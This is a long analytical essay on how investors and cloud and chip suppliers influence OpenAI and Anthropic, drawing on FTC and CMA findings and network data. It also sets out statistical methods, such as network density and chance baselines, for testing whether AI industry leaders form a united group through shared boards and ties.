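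Investors and suppliers gain little power through votes at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a foundation, a trust and the co-founders choose the directors. Their other three routes to influence matter more.

A single board seat gives its holder influence through one vote among seven or nine, early notice of plans and the chance to argue against them in private. But directors owe their duty to the company, even if an investor nominated them. An observer, such as the one Microsoft could once send to OpenAI's board, attends meetings and reads the board's papers but cannot vote.

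Contracts can give an investor narrower rights that last for years. A consultation right lets the investor discuss major decisions with managers. Exclusivity stops the developer from using other suppliers or distributors. Information rights let the investor see technical plans or accounts that competitors cannot.

A company that a developer depends on can influence it without any contractual right to do so. If a developer can get chips from only one company, that company can win concessions just by being slow to deliver. This influence shrinks as soon as the developer finds another source, so it can change much faster than a share structure. It is also the hardest kind to observe, because it can keep a developer from ever taking up some options, which leaves no record.

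### What American officials found in the contracts

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two American competition authorities, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff learned. By then, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

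The developers had promised to spend a large part of this money on the investors' cloud services, which staff called "circular spending". According to press reports, Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google, the latter more than Google had invested. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled investments and cloud contracts. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies linked the two, and one company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

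Some of the contract rights could affect what a developer does. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one contract effectively required the developer to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. That gives the cloud company a small say over the timing of releases.

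Cloud companies also learned a great deal from their partnerships with AI developers. One described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", according to the FTC staff's summary. Another saw its partnership as a bridge until its own models could compete. Microsoft has less to fear from a dispute with OpenAI because, according to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, it would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation" if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow.

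Suppliers may also affect who else can become a frontier developer. An employee at one cloud company complained that a few large customers, on steep discounts, were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. If partners get chips first, a new developer may never be able to compete.

Staff disguised who held most of these rights to protect trade secrets, and noted that companies used them to varying degrees. The findings are therefore good evidence of what suppliers could do, but weaker evidence of what they did. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the part on possible future effects because he thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support it. He told readers to skip that part or read it with "tremendous skepticism", but he voted to publish the report because he thought the company documents added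 to what was already public.

### How British officials judged Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) came closer to saying how much power each investor had, because British merger law required it to. Under that law, a company has material influence if it can affect another company's policy, de facto control if it can determine that policy, and full legal control if it holds a controlling interest. Material influence corresponds to influence as defined earlier, and the other two levels correspond to control.

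In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) covers money, computing power and intellectual property.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it few formal rights. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. Internal documents nevertheless showed that senior managers at the two companies were in regular contact, and that Microsoft sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

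Supplying computing power gave Microsoft more leverage. It was OpenAI's only supplier for years, while OpenAI's demand grew rapidly. The arrangement affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025, the two companies loosened the terms so that OpenAI could build extra capacity with other partners. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it most new orders first.

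The evidence on intellectual property was mixed. In early 2023, OpenAI wanted to collaborate with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. It discussed the idea with Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have accepted. Microsoft also pointed out that ChatGPT Enterprise, launched in August 2023, was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

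The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's reinstatement in 2023. Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of his dismissal. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that he, his executives and the staff had each played an important part.

During the investigation, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence over it. In September 2024, it instead described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. The later account is more specific, but OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring with Microsoft at the time and had a reason to make its partner look overbearing. The published decision omits most of the details at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot check them.

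The CMA's investigation may have weakened Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, even though the regulator never ruled against the company. While the CMA was deciding whether Microsoft had control, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board and loosened its exclusivity. The CMA relied on the second change when it concluded that Microsoft did not have control.

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no right to a board seat, and its agreement to supply computing power was not exclusive. It could consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights.

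UKTN (2024) reported that Amazon had the right to consult with Anthropic, to advise it on key issues, and to hear first about any change of control. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did not decide whether this amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply, according to Competition Intelligence's *CMA decides that Amazon/ Anthropic does not qualify for investigation* (2024). The CMA's clearance of the deal is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

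Google's consultation rights came from a side letter that it first signed with Anthropic in October 2022. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, learned of the letter only 18 months later, in April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon.

### Stakes and contracts in late 2026

Both regulators studied the industry when it was much smaller. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* reports that by September 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had each taken stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and signed large contracts to supply them.

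| Supplier | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | What it sells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 24% | Up to $5 billion pledged in November 2025, and part of the $26 billion private placement in November 2026 | Cloud computing. In late 2025, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion and Anthropic $30 billion |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion pledged in February 2026 | $8 billion invested by the end of 2024; stake capped at 12% | Cloud computing and its own chips, including a $38 billion contract with OpenAI from November 2025 |
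| Google | Size not public | Worth more than $100 billion at the offer price | Cloud computing and its own chips |
| Nvidia | $30 billion pledged in February 2026 | Up to $10 billion pledged in November 2025, and part of the private placement | AI chips, mostly through cloud companies |

These figures mix cash already paid with pledges that may have conditions. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive was saying the figure had never been a commitment.

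Each supplier has less power over a developer that has several. Anthropic can buy computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so none of them can cut it off as completely as Microsoft could once have cut off OpenAI. But Anthropic would struggle without them as a group. Its huge purchase commitments also take away its best bargaining threat, which is to buy elsewhere, though they oblige the suppliers to deliver.

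Suppliers now depend on developers too. Infobae reported that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in a single quarter. One of the cloud companies in the FTC's study reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally. That was plausible when the commitments were a few billion dollars, but capacity meant for a customer with a $250 billion commitment would be much harder to resell.

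Circular deals make these relationships look larger than they are. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's servers. If providing that computing power costs the cloud company $5 billion, its net outlay is $7 billion (10 − 8 + 5), yet it gets shares priced at $10 billion and reports $8 billion of sales. The deal gives the cloud company a customer tied to its servers, but no more votes than the shares carry.

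Some loops run through several companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42 helped to found the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft. Only a tiny part of OpenAI's spending could have come from Microsoft's $1.5 billion, so the loop is better evidence of ties between the companies than of money circulating among them.

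### Mapping the suppliers

Cen and colleagues, who collected these examples, tried to measure such connections across the industry. For each of their 36 starting companies, they searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for news of partnerships and deals. A language model read each article twice and recorded which organisations were linked, how, and in which direction. After they removed duplicates and rarely mentioned names, the main network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

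Google had the most ties, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. When the ranking took account of who supplies whom, the chipmaker TSMC came first, and governments and large corporate customers came near the bottom. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about 80% of the ties. Chips and computing were the most concentrated part of the industry. The 740 companies there were about as concentrated as a market of 18 equal companies.

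An algorithm that groups organisations by how often they deal with one another put OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank in one cluster, Anthropic and Amazon in another, and Google and Nvidia each in their own. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei formed a Chinese cluster. About 55% of all ties were between clusters. The result partly supports both sides of the dispute, because the rivals have separate circles of partners but those circles overlap heavily.

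The ranking of the best-connected companies is weak evidence of power. All 15 organisations with the most ties were among the 36 that Cen and colleagues searched for by name, so the method was bound to find a lot about them. TSMC's position is more informative because TSMC was not one of the 36.

The map also counts ties without weighing them, so a press release about a shared product can count as much as a contract worth billions. About four-fifths of the ties rest on a single document. The sources are mostly in English, so the map probably misses many Chinese deals. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had a wrong detail, and they could not check the sources for the other four. The check shows that the recorded ties are mostly real, but not how many are missing. For example, no search of public documents in 2023 could have found Google's side letter.

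### Investors who backed both sides

At least 95 investors had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. OpenAI had about 230 investors in all and Anthropic about 300, which makes about 435 once the shared investors are counted only once. The 95 made up about 41% of OpenAI's investors, 32% of Anthropic's and 22% of the combined total.

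Counts of shared investors don't measure influence, because they treat Microsoft, with 24% of OpenAI, and someone who bought a few shares from a former employee as one investor each. PitchBook's lists include people who bought indirectly from existing shareholders and may never have dealt with the company. NDTV reported in June 2026 that almost 30 of the roughly 90 shared investors then known were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often spread their money across many investments.

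Most of OpenAI's investors must have small holdings. Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and SoftBank together own about 58% of the company, which leaves about 42% for the staff and some 228 other investors. Even if the staff owned nothing, those investors would hold less than 0.2% each on average.

Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct competitors because they considered it a conflict of interest. They also took larger stakes and sat on boards. When Facebook went public in 2012, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on the board.

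The norm was already weakening in 2023, when Sound Ventures, an OpenAI investor, wanted to put money into Anthropic. It asked Altman and Dario Amodei for permission, and both agreed. In October 2024, OpenAI tried to restore the old rule. According to The Information, it asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round to stop backing Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity (a search company) and Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever's new company). The request was not binding, and one large investor said OpenAI's objection alone would not be enough to stop it.

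It did not stop others either. Microsoft and Nvidia both took part in that round, and 13 months later they pledged up to $15 billion to Anthropic. In February 2026, Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor since 2021, was expected to join Anthropic's next round, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). When Anthropic announced another round that spring, at least 13 of the 31 investors it named also held stakes in OpenAI. A few firms had still backed only one of the two companies, with Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital investing in OpenAI and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst in Anthropic.

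The main cause was probably the amount of money the developers needed. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its listing, while Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion. A developer that needs so much cannot be selective about its investors, and few large funds want to risk having no stake in the winner.

The episode is better evidence of the developers' power over investors than of investors' power over developers. Sound Ventures asked the chief executives for permission, and OpenAI felt it could tell its backers whom to avoid. By 2026, neither side could dictate to the other.

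### Could shared investors align the two rivals?

Someone who owns part of two competitors has less to gain from competition between them. Suppose an investor owns a fraction *a* of Anthropic and *b* of OpenAI, and Anthropic is considering a price cut that would add *G* to its own value and take *L* from OpenAI's. The investor benefits only if *aG* is greater than *bL*. If *G* is $10 billion, *L* is $12 billion and the investor owns 0.1% of each company, the investor gains $10 million and loses $12 million, so would prefer that Anthropic not cut its prices. An Anthropic investor with no OpenAI shares would favour the cut.

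Economists disagree about whether it matters in practice when the same investors own shares in competing companies. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that American air fares were several per cent higher because the same large funds owned shares in competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares rather than their ownership.

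The case is weaker for AI developers because outside shareholders have far less voting power at OpenAI and Anthropic than the funds had at the airlines they owned. In the example above, a co-founder who owned 1.5% of Anthropic and nothing in OpenAI would gain $150 million from the price cut and have a say in whether it happened.

Small shareholders could matter in other ways. They may hear about both companies' plans, and a private company that needs to raise money every few months has to care what its investors think. They also share an interest in light regulation and high share prices across the industry. But the developers' leaders already want those things, so any agreement among them is hard to attribute to investors.

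The four big suppliers are much better placed than the other shared investors to push OpenAI and Anthropic in the same direction. They have large stakes in both developers and sell what both need, and some have a right to be consulted. But the suppliers are also rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for cloud customers, and all three train their own models.

All four have an interest in both developers buying more computing power. A supplier might therefore welcome a price war that the small investor in the example would oppose, because lower prices lead to more use and more demand for chips. For the same reason, suppliers would be slow to support a joint decision to train fewer or smaller models. If they align the two developers at all, they probably do so towards growth, which both were already pursuing. A supplier pressing both companies to accept the same limit, even though it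 would reduce the supplier's own sales, would be much stronger evidence of a group with a common purpose, but no such case has become public.

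## How to test whether leaders form a united group

Leaders of rival companies can share investors and suppliers without forming a group. The political scientist James Meisel set three conditions for a ruling group in *The myth of the ruling class* (1962, first published in 1958), his study of Gaetano Mosca, the Italian theorist who argued that a minority rules every society. Members must be aware of being a group, hold together, and have a common will to act. Meisel called the last condition conspiracy, but he did not mean secret plotting.

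### What each condition would look like

These conditions are abstract, so a researcher has to decide in advance what evidence would show that a set of AI leaders meets them or fails to.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of being a group | Leaders, asked separately, name the same people as belonging with them | Leaders name only their own colleagues, or describe the others as opponents |
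| Coherence | Leaders of different companies have more ties to one another than chance would produce | Most ties run inside each company, or other executives have just as many |
| Common will to act | Members agree on a position and keep to it when it costs them something | Members act alike only when each would have done so alone |

For awareness, leaders have to think of themselves as being on the same side. Knowing who the others are is not enough, because leaders of rival companies also watch one another closely. A researcher could ask 30 leaders separately whose agreement the industry would need before it adopted a common rule, and calculate what share of their choices are mutual. If each leader picked ten of the other 29 at random, about a third of the choices (10/29) would be mutual, so only a much higher share would suggest a group.

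Coherence, or cohesion, is easier to measure because many ties between leaders leave records. A common will to act is the hardest condition to test, because people with the same interests often behave alike without coordinating. One sign of a common will would be leaders punishing a colleague who abandoned a common position.

People can meet two of the conditions and fail the third. For example, generals who trained at the same academy may know who belongs to their circle and remain close friends, yet fight on opposite sides of a civil war. Even people who meet all three cannot be said to rule unless they also win disputes, as Dahl required.

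### Turning lists of names into a network

Researchers usually measure cohesion with network analysis, which starts from a table of people and organisations. *Who Sits Where?* (Sancheti, Karlapalem and Vemuri, 2026), a study of Indian company boards, illustrates the method with six companies and six directors. In the table below, 1 means that the director sits on the company's board.

| Director | A | B | C | D | E | F |
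|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strength of the tie between two directors is the number of columns in which both have a 1. If *x*(*i*, *j*) is the entry for director *i* and company *j*, the strength of the tie between directors *i* and *k* is the sum of *x*(*i*, *j*) × *x*(*k*, *j*) over all companies. Directors 1 and 2 sit together on the boards of A and B, so their tie has a strength of 2. Comparing columns instead of rows gives the ties between companies. A and C have a tie of strength 1 because Director 1 sits on both boards.

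Density is the number of ties that exist divided by the number that could exist, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* people or companies. The six companies have 6 of 15 possible ties, a density of 0.4. The six directors have 12 of 15, a density of 0.8. Ten of those 12 ties come from company B, whose five directors all count as tied to one another. Much of the directors' density therefore reflects the size of one board, which makes it weak evidence of a close community.

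Density also cannot distinguish one group from two. Suppose 30 leaders split into two circles of 15, with every possible tie inside each circle and none between them. The density is 0.48, and a single connected group of 30 could have the same density.

Centrality measures how well placed one person or company is. *Where is the global corporate elite?* (Heemskerk, Takes and colleagues, 2016) ranked cities partly by two such measures. Degree centrality counts direct ties, and company B has the most, with four. Betweenness centrality counts how often a person or company lies on the shortest path between two others. B lies on the shortest path between eight of the ten pairs formed by the other five companies.

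B's central position doesn't show that it is powerful, because a central company may only pass on news. *Who Rules America?* quotes three network analysts who call influence and power "hypotheses about the potential consequences of centrality". A researcher needs evidence from decisions to test those hypotheses.

To find tightly linked cores, researchers often start with cliques, sets in which everybody has a tie to everybody else. Companies A, B and C form a clique, as do Directors 1 to 5. One missing tie breaks a clique, so researchers also use looser definitions. In *Models of core/periphery structures*, Borgatti and Everett (2000) formalised the idea of a dense core surrounded by people who have ties to the core but few to each other. The united-group view predicts a single core that includes leaders from most of the developers. A separate core at each developer would fit the rival-founders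 view better.

### How earlier studies tested unity

Higley and Moore (1981), in *Elite Integration in the United States and Australia*, compared the networks of national leaders in the two countries. They used surveys of leaders' contacts on particular issues, so a tie meant that two people had dealt with each other over something that mattered to them. The American network of nearly 900 people contained one large central circle and many small cliques, mostly of people with the same interests or from the same kind of institution.

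Higley and Moore found similarly structured networks of leaders in both countries. The networks included more kinds of leader, and depended less on social class, than Mills's theory of a power elite would suggest, but they were more centralised than pluralists would expect. Higley and Moore called such elites "consensually integrated". Such a central circle can link people who disagree strongly about policy, so finding one among AI leaders would not show that they wanted the same things.

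The study did not compare these countries with one whose leaders were deeply divided. It is therefore good evidence that two stable democracies had similar networks, but weaker evidence that such networks distinguish a united group of leaders from a divided one.

The sociologist Charles Kadushin studied friendship, which is a more demanding test than contact over an issue. His 1995 article examined the inner circle of French finance during the last years of a Socialist government. Whether people had graduated from ENA, the school that trained France's senior officials, best predicted who was friends with whom. Social prestige, party and place of residence also mattered. The friendships divided the circle into two halves that cooperated and competed with each other.

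Frank and Yasumoto (1996), in *Embedding Subgroups in a Sociogram*, reanalysed the friendships among 28 of these financiers. Their computer program moved people between groups until friendships were as concentrated inside the groups as possible. It scored each arrangement by an odds ratio, the odds that two people in the same group are friends divided by the odds for two people in different groups. For example, if 30 pairs inside the groups are friends and 20 are not, while 30 pairs across groups are friends and 120 are not, the ratio is (30/20) / (30/120), or 6.

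A program that looks for groups will find some even where none exist, so Frank and Yasumoto compared the result with chance. They calculated that if people ignored the groups when making friends, friendships would be this concentrated within groups less than once in 1,000 times. The program found four groups. One consisted mostly of socialists who had attended ENA, and another of people whom conservative prime ministers had appointed. The other two had formed around an advisory firm and a struggle for control of a large bank.

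The financier whom the others considered most influential had only one friend in his own group. He had kept another of its members from taking control of the bank. Two financiers at the centre of their groups had little influence, and people described them as "too nice" or "too social". Frank and Yasumoto explained that having many friends in one circle restrains people, because if they attack one friend they may lose several. A researcher who looked for power by counting friendships would have picked the wrong people. However, the data cover a single moment, so they cannot fully rule out that the influential financier once had more friends and lost them by fighting.

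*Linking action to social structure within a system* (Frank and Yasumoto, 1998) is a later analysis of the same elite that estimated how friendship affected behaviour. Financiers avoided hostile action against members of their own friendship group, but tended to support people outside it. If AI leaders behaved similarly, friendships between them might explain why a dispute never reached court, but would not show that they had a common programme.

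In *The Structure of Corporate Political Action* (1992), Mizruchi tested common action itself, before he came to think that American business leaders had lost their unity. He asked when business unites rather than whether it does. He studied 57 large manufacturers, mostly the three largest in each of 19 industries. For each of the 1,596 possible pairs, he compared which candidates for Congress the two companies' political committees gave money to in 1979 and 1980.

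He measured the similarity between two companies by dividing the number of candidates both supported by the square root of the product of the numbers each supported. If one company gave to 100 candidates, another gave to 25, and they had ten in common, the similarity would be 10/√(100 × 25), or 0.2. Without this adjustment, companies that gave to hundreds of candidates would look united simply because their lists were long.

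*Cohesion, equivalence, and similarity of behavior* (Mizruchi, 1993) found that companies that shared a director gave to more of the same political candidates. Having directors on the boards of the same banks and insurance companies was a better predictor. Among the 45 companies with at least one shared director in the sample, the average similarity in giving was 0.257. Each bank or insurer that a pair had in common was associated with an increase of about 0.027. A shared director was associated with an increase of only 0.009, which could easily have been chance.

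Mizruchi tested his results by keeping the pattern of ties and shuffling which company held which place in it. He did this 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced an effect as large as the real one. For ties through banks and insurers, this happened in fewer than 1% of the shuffles. An ordinary significance test would have been misleading, because each of the 45 companies appears in 44 pairs and one unusual company can affect all 44.

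The effect was reliable but small. The two kinds of tie together explained about 5% of the variation in similarity, although Mizruchi's fuller analysis, with more factors, explained considerably more. When he also considered how central each company was, direct ties between two companies no longer mattered. Two central companies tended to support the same candidates whether or not they shared a director.

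Mizruchi could not tell why companies with ties to the same banks behaved alike. The banks might have influenced the companies, or the companies might have copied one another to win the banks' favour. AI developers that depend on the same cloud companies could likewise adopt similar policies without their leaders discussing them.

### Comparing ties with chance

People who study leaders often find that a short chain of acquaintances connects almost any two of them. This is not very surprising, because a director with 14 fellow directors, each of whom has 13 others, can reach up to 14 × 13 × 13, or 2,366, people in three steps. Researchers call a network a "small world" if its members form close clusters but short chains still connect nearly everyone.

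In 2001, Mark Newman, Steven Strogatz and Duncan Watts tested whether clustering among company directors needed a social explanation. They measured the probability that two directors who each shared a board with the same third person also shared a board with each other. Among directors of the largest American companies, it was 0.588. They then calculated the probability for a network in which each director held the same number of seats as in the real one, and boards were the same sizes, but seats were assigned at random. It was 0.590, so the clustering among directors was almost exactly what chance would produce.

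The comparison keeps each person's number of seats fixed, so it can show whether directors clustered more than they would under random seating, but not why some people had so many seats to begin with. The united-group view also makes a claim about that. To test it, a researcher has to imagine boards choosing members from a pool of qualified people.

Suppose five AI developers each pick a board of ten at random from the same 500 qualified people. Each member of one board has a 10/500 chance of also sitting on any given other board, so two boards share 10 × 10/500, or 0.2, members on average. Five boards form ten pairs, so they would have an average of two shared seats by chance alone. Finding two shared seats would therefore not be evidence that the leaders form a united group.

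If the pool contains 5,000 people, the average falls to 0.2, and two or more shared seats would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The same finding would then look like strong evidence of a connected group.

| People in the pool | Average number of shared seats | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | About 60% |
| 2,750 | 0.36 | About 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | About 1.7% |

The result therefore depends on the choice of pool. A pool of only former chief executives and senior officials might contain 500 people, while adding professors, doctors and heads of charities might raise it to 5,000. Two shared seats would have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, the common standard for significance, only if the pool contained more than about 2,750 people.

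A supporter of the united-group view could reasonably object that the small pool is itself the evidence. If boards consider only 500 people because those are the people their members know, a test that starts from those 500 builds in the closed circle and so will find nothing unusual. Researchers should therefore define the pool by the experience the job requires, not by whom boards have tended to appoint, and publish results for several pools.

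The random draw is also unrealistic because it ignores the American ban on directors serving two competitors. Under that ban, we would expect rival developers to share almost no directors even if their leaders were close friends, so the absence of shared directors is weak evidence against a united group.

A researcher could avoid some of these problems by comparing AI leaders with leaders of equally large American software, chip or drug companies and counting the same ties in each group. The researcher must choose which ties to count before looking at the data, because someone who checks 20 unrelated kinds of tie, from universities to charities, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding, by luck, at least one that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

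### Mistakes that create or hide a group

The easiest mistake is to count contact as agreement. Two people may meet every week because they are negotiating a settlement. Friendship is better evidence, but it can break under political pressure. One French financier stopped speaking to a socialist friend when he accepted a post from a conservative prime minister, and they made up only after the government changed. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together and later opposed each other in court. Researchers therefore need to record whether a tie is friendly, hostile or professional, and when it existed.

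Another mistake is to draw the boundary around people already known to be friends. Sancheti and colleagues collected their Indian data by starting from one company or director and following the links outwards, reaching more than 50,000 directors and 85,000 companies. This is an efficient way to explore a network, but everyone it finds is linked to the starting point, so it cannot show whether the whole business community is connected. It is also more likely to reach people with many posts, which may partly explain why 58.6% of the directors had held posts at two or more companies, though India's family-owned business groups, which often have many companies, probably matter too. Similarly, someone who began with Altman's friends, then added their friends, would find a connected group with Altman near the middle.

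The boundary can also be too wide. Heemskerk and colleagues noted that earlier studies had usually covered a few hundred of the largest corporations, while theirs covered more than five million connected companies. A larger sample lets researchers find groups they did not expect, including groups that cross national borders. But Heemskerk and colleagues acknowledged that a director shared by two small companies in neighbouring towns is hardly a tie within a global elite. For AI, a sample of every start-up in San Francisco would mostly show acquaintance among people who work in the same city.

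Formal records also miss informal ties, such as those between former flatmates or executives in a private group chat. Missing ties make close groups harder to detect, and this effect is larger than the drop in measured density. Suppose records include each real tie with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The measured density is then half the true density on average. But three people who all know each other appear as a trio only if the records include all three of their ties, which happens one time in eight. A group of four friends has six ties, so it appears complete only one time in 64. A study that relies on public records could therefore find many scattered ties and miss the small circle that connects them.

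## Shared directors, careers and advisers

Ties between developers are easiest to find in board seats, which are better documented than friendships. The law also discourages shared directors, because the Clayton Act of 1914 bans directors from serving two competitors whether or not the overlap does any harm.

### How common shared directors are

Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025) found in *Anticompetitive Directors* that many companies break this rule. They used PitchBook's data on 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America, and its lists of which companies compete. They counted personal interlocks, in which one person sits on two competitors' boards, and investor-level interlocks, in which two people from the same investment firm sit on the boards of different competitors.

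Only 5.4% of the companies had an interlock of either kind, but PitchBook listed an average of 3.5 directors per company, and real boards are at least twice that size. Miles and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 21,294 companies with five or more known directors. Of these, 8.1% had a personal interlock, 9.9% had an investor-level one, and 13.4% had at least one. The 13.4% figure may still be too low, because many boards have more than five members. It could also be too high for companies in general, because companies whose directors are easy to find are probably better connected than most. In information technology, the sector nearest to AI developers, 16.9% of companies had an interlock of either kind and 9.5% had a personal one.

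Investment firms employed about two-thirds of the people behind the personal interlocks, and in 36% of the interlocks the employer had invested in both competitors. The firm had usually invested before its employee joined the board, or on the same day. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic mostly can't get board seats this way. OpenAI's investors elect no directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic's preferred shareholders had one seat, held by Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Under the share structure that came with the listing, investors no longer have their own seat.

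The ban also has gaps. Under its wording, nobody may "at the same time, serve as a director or officer in any two corporations" that compete. It therefore does not cover someone who leaves one board before joining the other or, on a plain reading, a trustee or consultant. A company may share directors with its suppliers and customers. The law on investor-level interlocks is unsettled. Some courts have held that the ban does not apply to parent companies when only their subsidiaries compete, which could matter for xAI inside SpaceX and DeepMind inside Alphabet. Miles and colleagues think those courts were wrong.

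Breaking the rule usually has little consequence beyond the director's resignation. In 2009, for example, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board after the FTC challenged his position there.

### Who sits at OpenAI and Anthropic

| Body | Members in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 11 directors | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Paul Christiano, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
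| OpenAI's company board | The same people, except Christiano and Kolter, who attend as non-voting observers |
| Anthropic's board, seven seats | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, and two seats without a named holder when Anthropic was preparing to list |
| Anthropic's trust, five seats | Neil Shah (chair), Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, Christopher Stubbs, and one vacancy |

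None of the 11 people at OpenAI is also among the nine at Anthropic, but this is weak evidence against a united group. If both sets were drawn at random from a pool of 500 qualified people, they would have nobody in common about 82% of the time. The ban on shared directors makes an overlap between the two boards even less likely.

More ties appear when the search includes past positions, the other developers and investors. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, turns up most often.

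| Person | Post at one developer | Tie to another | At the same time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation director since September 2026 | Trustee at Anthropic, 2023–24 | No |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic director | Earlier a director of Facebook and Microsoft | No |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic director | Earlier Microsoft's finance chief | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | OpenAI director | Facebook director, 2013–19 | No |
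| Bret Taylor | Chair of both OpenAI boards | Earlier Facebook's chief technology officer | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI director | Earlier Facebook's chief technology officer | No |
| Reid Hoffman | Microsoft director from 2017 | OpenAI director until 2023 | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | OpenAI director | Director of BlackRock, whose funds bought Anthropic shares in 2025 | Yes, through an investor |
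| Marc Andreessen | Meta director from 2008 | His venture firm invested in OpenAI and xAI | Yes, through an investor |

Among companies, the big suppliers with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic have the widest ties. Google also has a tie to SpaceX, where it bought shares in 2015.

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, is the only person in the table who sat on two developers' boards at once. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with companies his venture firm had backed. Ogunlesi probably has ties to the most developers, because BlackRock is also one of the largest outside shareholders in Meta and Alphabet. But BlackRock casts less than 3% of the votes at each, so Ogunlesi may have access to many developers without much power over any except OpenAI.

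Hastings and Desmond-Hellmann served on Facebook's board together for six years, alongside Zuckerberg and Andreessen. They now help oversee rival developers, and they surely know each other well. The loose form of the united-group view predicts ties like this.

Four of the 20 people in the first table have worked for Facebook or sat on its board. How surprising that is depends on how many suitable candidates have a Facebook past. If one in ten did, four or more of the 20 would have one by chance about 13% of the time. If one in 20 did, this would happen less than 2% of the time. Facebook has been one of the largest technology companies for over a decade and has employed many people who later ran others, so one in ten could be realistic. The test also needs to be stricter if Facebook was picked out after reading the list, because some company was bound to appear more often than the rest.

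Vince and Vélez both worked at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, Vince for 26 years, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Vélez was later a partner at Sequoia Capital, which has backed OpenAI and was expected to back Anthropic too. Vince belongs to the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives through which, in Domhoff's view, business leaders can reach agreement. These two appointments tie OpenAI more to American finance in general than to other developers.

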